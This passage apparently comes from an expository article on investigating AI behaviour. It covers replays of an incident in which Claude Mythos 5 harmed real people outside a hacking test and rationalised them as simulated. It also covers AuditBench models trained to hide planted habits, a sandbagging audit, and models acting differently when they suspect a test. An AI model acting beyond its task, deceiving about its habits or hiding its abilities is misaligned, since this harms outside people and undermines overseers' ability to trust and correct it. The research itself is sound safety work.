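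The strongest claim is that the rule produces the verdicts. For this to be true, some part of the model would have to work out whether the payment falls within the 12 months, and the verdict would have to depend on the result. A model that compared each applicant with similar ones from its training could give the same verdicts without doing this. Verdicts that stop fitting the rule in unusual cases would refute the claim, but behaviour alone can't fully establish it. Researchers with internal access can get closer by altering the activations that seem to track the date and checking whether the verdict changes as the rule predicts.

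In the repeated games, the alternating Qwen agents' next move was easy to predict, and they acted as if following the rule "do the opposite of last time", but they might only have been avoiding the letter they had just written. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by swapping the letters of the two moves after every round. An agent that avoids repeating a letter would then make the same move each time, while one that alternates between moves would have to repeat the letter.

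### Replaying one decision

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, applied this approach to a serious failure. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 took harmful action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that it caused no real-world harm. The model had described these people as simulated characters, so an obvious explanation was that it didn't know they were real.

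In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this by replaying the decision. On a long task, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before a key step, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulated environment without internet access.

In every version, they replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added between 0 and 16 clarifications, for example that the people were real and outside the permitted targets, and ran 25 replays at each of nine levels. Separately, they gave the model the same summaries and asked whether the action would harm a real person and whether the task allowed it.

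The clarifications changed Mythos 5's answers but not its actions. It took about four of them, on average, before the model said more often than not that the action was harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it still continued in all 25 runs (95% Wilson confidence interval: 87% to 100%). When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs (4% to 30%).

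Supplying the missing information didn't lower the rate, so its absence can't be the whole explanation. The model wasn't simply ignoring the summary either, since a direct prohibition there stopped it in most runs. Its answers were also a poor guide to its behaviour, because someone who only asked Mythos 5 about this situation would probably have expected it to stop.

It is less clear that the model made a judgement and then acted against it, because a question about harm draws attention to harm and the task itself may not. The wording of the question also mattered. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where, when asked, they said that continuing would harm real people. When the question was only whether the target was real, just three of them showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

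The edited summary also still listed the attack among its next steps, so Mythos 5 may partly have been following its own earlier plan, much as models tend to repeat an earlier verdict in the same conversation. Deleting the plan and keeping the clarifications would test this. The researchers also added the clarifications in random bundles, so the results don't show what each one did. Adding the prohibition was the closest they came to changing a single fact.

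All of these replays began from a run that had already gone wrong, so the 100% rate measures how often the model continues on that course, not how often it starts. In the original test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

#### Was the reasoning motivated?

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in motivated reasoning, meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it complete the task. When they asked whether the target was real, it often gave bad arguments that he was simulated. For example, it took a file written for an AI coding assistant as a sign that no human ran the project, although many programmers use such assistants. The researchers found 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated.

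That one-sidedness is weaker evidence of motivated reasoning than it seems. The target was real, so any argument that he was simulated had to contain a mistake, while a poor argument that he was real is easier to overlook. A replay in which the target really was part of the test would be a useful control. If the model then gave equally bad arguments that he was real whenever that helped it complete the task, the evidence would be much stronger.

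One of the 16 clarifications was that the attack would not help with the task, and the model continued anyway, which doesn't fit the simplest version of the explanation. But as the runs went on, Mythos 5 increasingly said, when asked, that the attack would help and that the target was simulated. Another model reviewed the new evidence in these 25 runs and judged that it pointed against a link between the target and the test in 18 of them and supported a link in only one. This makes it less likely that Mythos 5 was responding to what it had found. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

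#### The same result for different reasons

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 would therefore look identical in a record of final outcomes.

In their reasoning text, GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as its reason for stopping, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that the action was harmful or outside the task. If these reasons are accurate, removing the obstacles should make GPT-5.5 more dangerous but should not affect Opus 5.5. That experiment would provide better evidence than the text, because models often don't mention what influenced them. A fuller record of actions also helps distinguish the models, because GPT-5.5 sometimes developed an attack without carrying it out, which Opus 5.5 did not do.

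Opus 5.5 may also have held back because it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend). Newer Claude models voiced this suspicion much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement would remain if the models suspected nothing. Some models also suspected, correctly, that the environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate of attempting the final step is hard to interpret.

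### Finding a planted habit

Nobody knows the true cause of Mythos 5's behaviour, so nobody can check whether the investigators found it. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a known habit into a model and asking someone else to identify it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) did this with 56 versions of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 habits, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and was trained not to admit it. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if a language model acting as judge decided that at least one guess was right.

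| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools also used a helper model to produce many varied prompts. Without the helper, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues call all three black-box because none of them uses activations, but the tools need more control over the format than an ordinary chat window gives.

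Every tool that used internals did worse than the best of these. The investigator always had the chat as well, so this can't mean that internals contain less information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator sometimes underused its tools, mistook noise for a signal or failed to turn good evidence into a correct guess. A more capable investigator might benefit more from these tools. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, internal interventions revealed bias that output tests had missed, but the researchers already knew what to look for.

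The average also obscures large differences between habits. With chat only, the investigator identified a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. Results also depended on whether a model had learned its habit from example conversations or from documents that described it. Having the model continue plain text worked in 83 to 87% of runs on the document-trained models, but brought much smaller gains on the others. Unusual prompts thus revealed a difference between models trained to have the same habit.

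Even a correct guess about a model's behaviour identifies only a recurring pattern, not the reasoning behind it. For example, an investigator who correctly reports that a model flatters users hasn't shown whether the model is trying to please them or copying a style of writing.

The success rates also don't account for wrong guesses. A run with one right guess and nine wrong ones scores the same as a run in which every guess is right. A list of ten common faults, written without talking to the model, would presumably include the model's true habit some of the time. That rate would be a good baseline for the 35.5%.

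*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how serious false positives can be. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, including two that sandbagged, and tried to make those two hard to identify. Another team had 160 person-hours to find them using transcripts, prompts and probes of the models' activations. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly accused all three harmless models. Three of its four accusations were false, slightly worse than accusing models at random.

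The investigators had internal access to the models as well as chat access, but this did not solve the problem. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms. In an earlier practice round with simpler models, the investigators used only transcripts and prompts and mostly succeeded, though they again missed one of the two sandbaggers. The study had one team of investigators and ten models in all, too few to give reliable error rates.

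The investigators did slightly better when they could also train the models, classifying two of the five correctly. Training on one worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so a higher score could mean that a model had been hiding an ability or that it had just learned it from the training.
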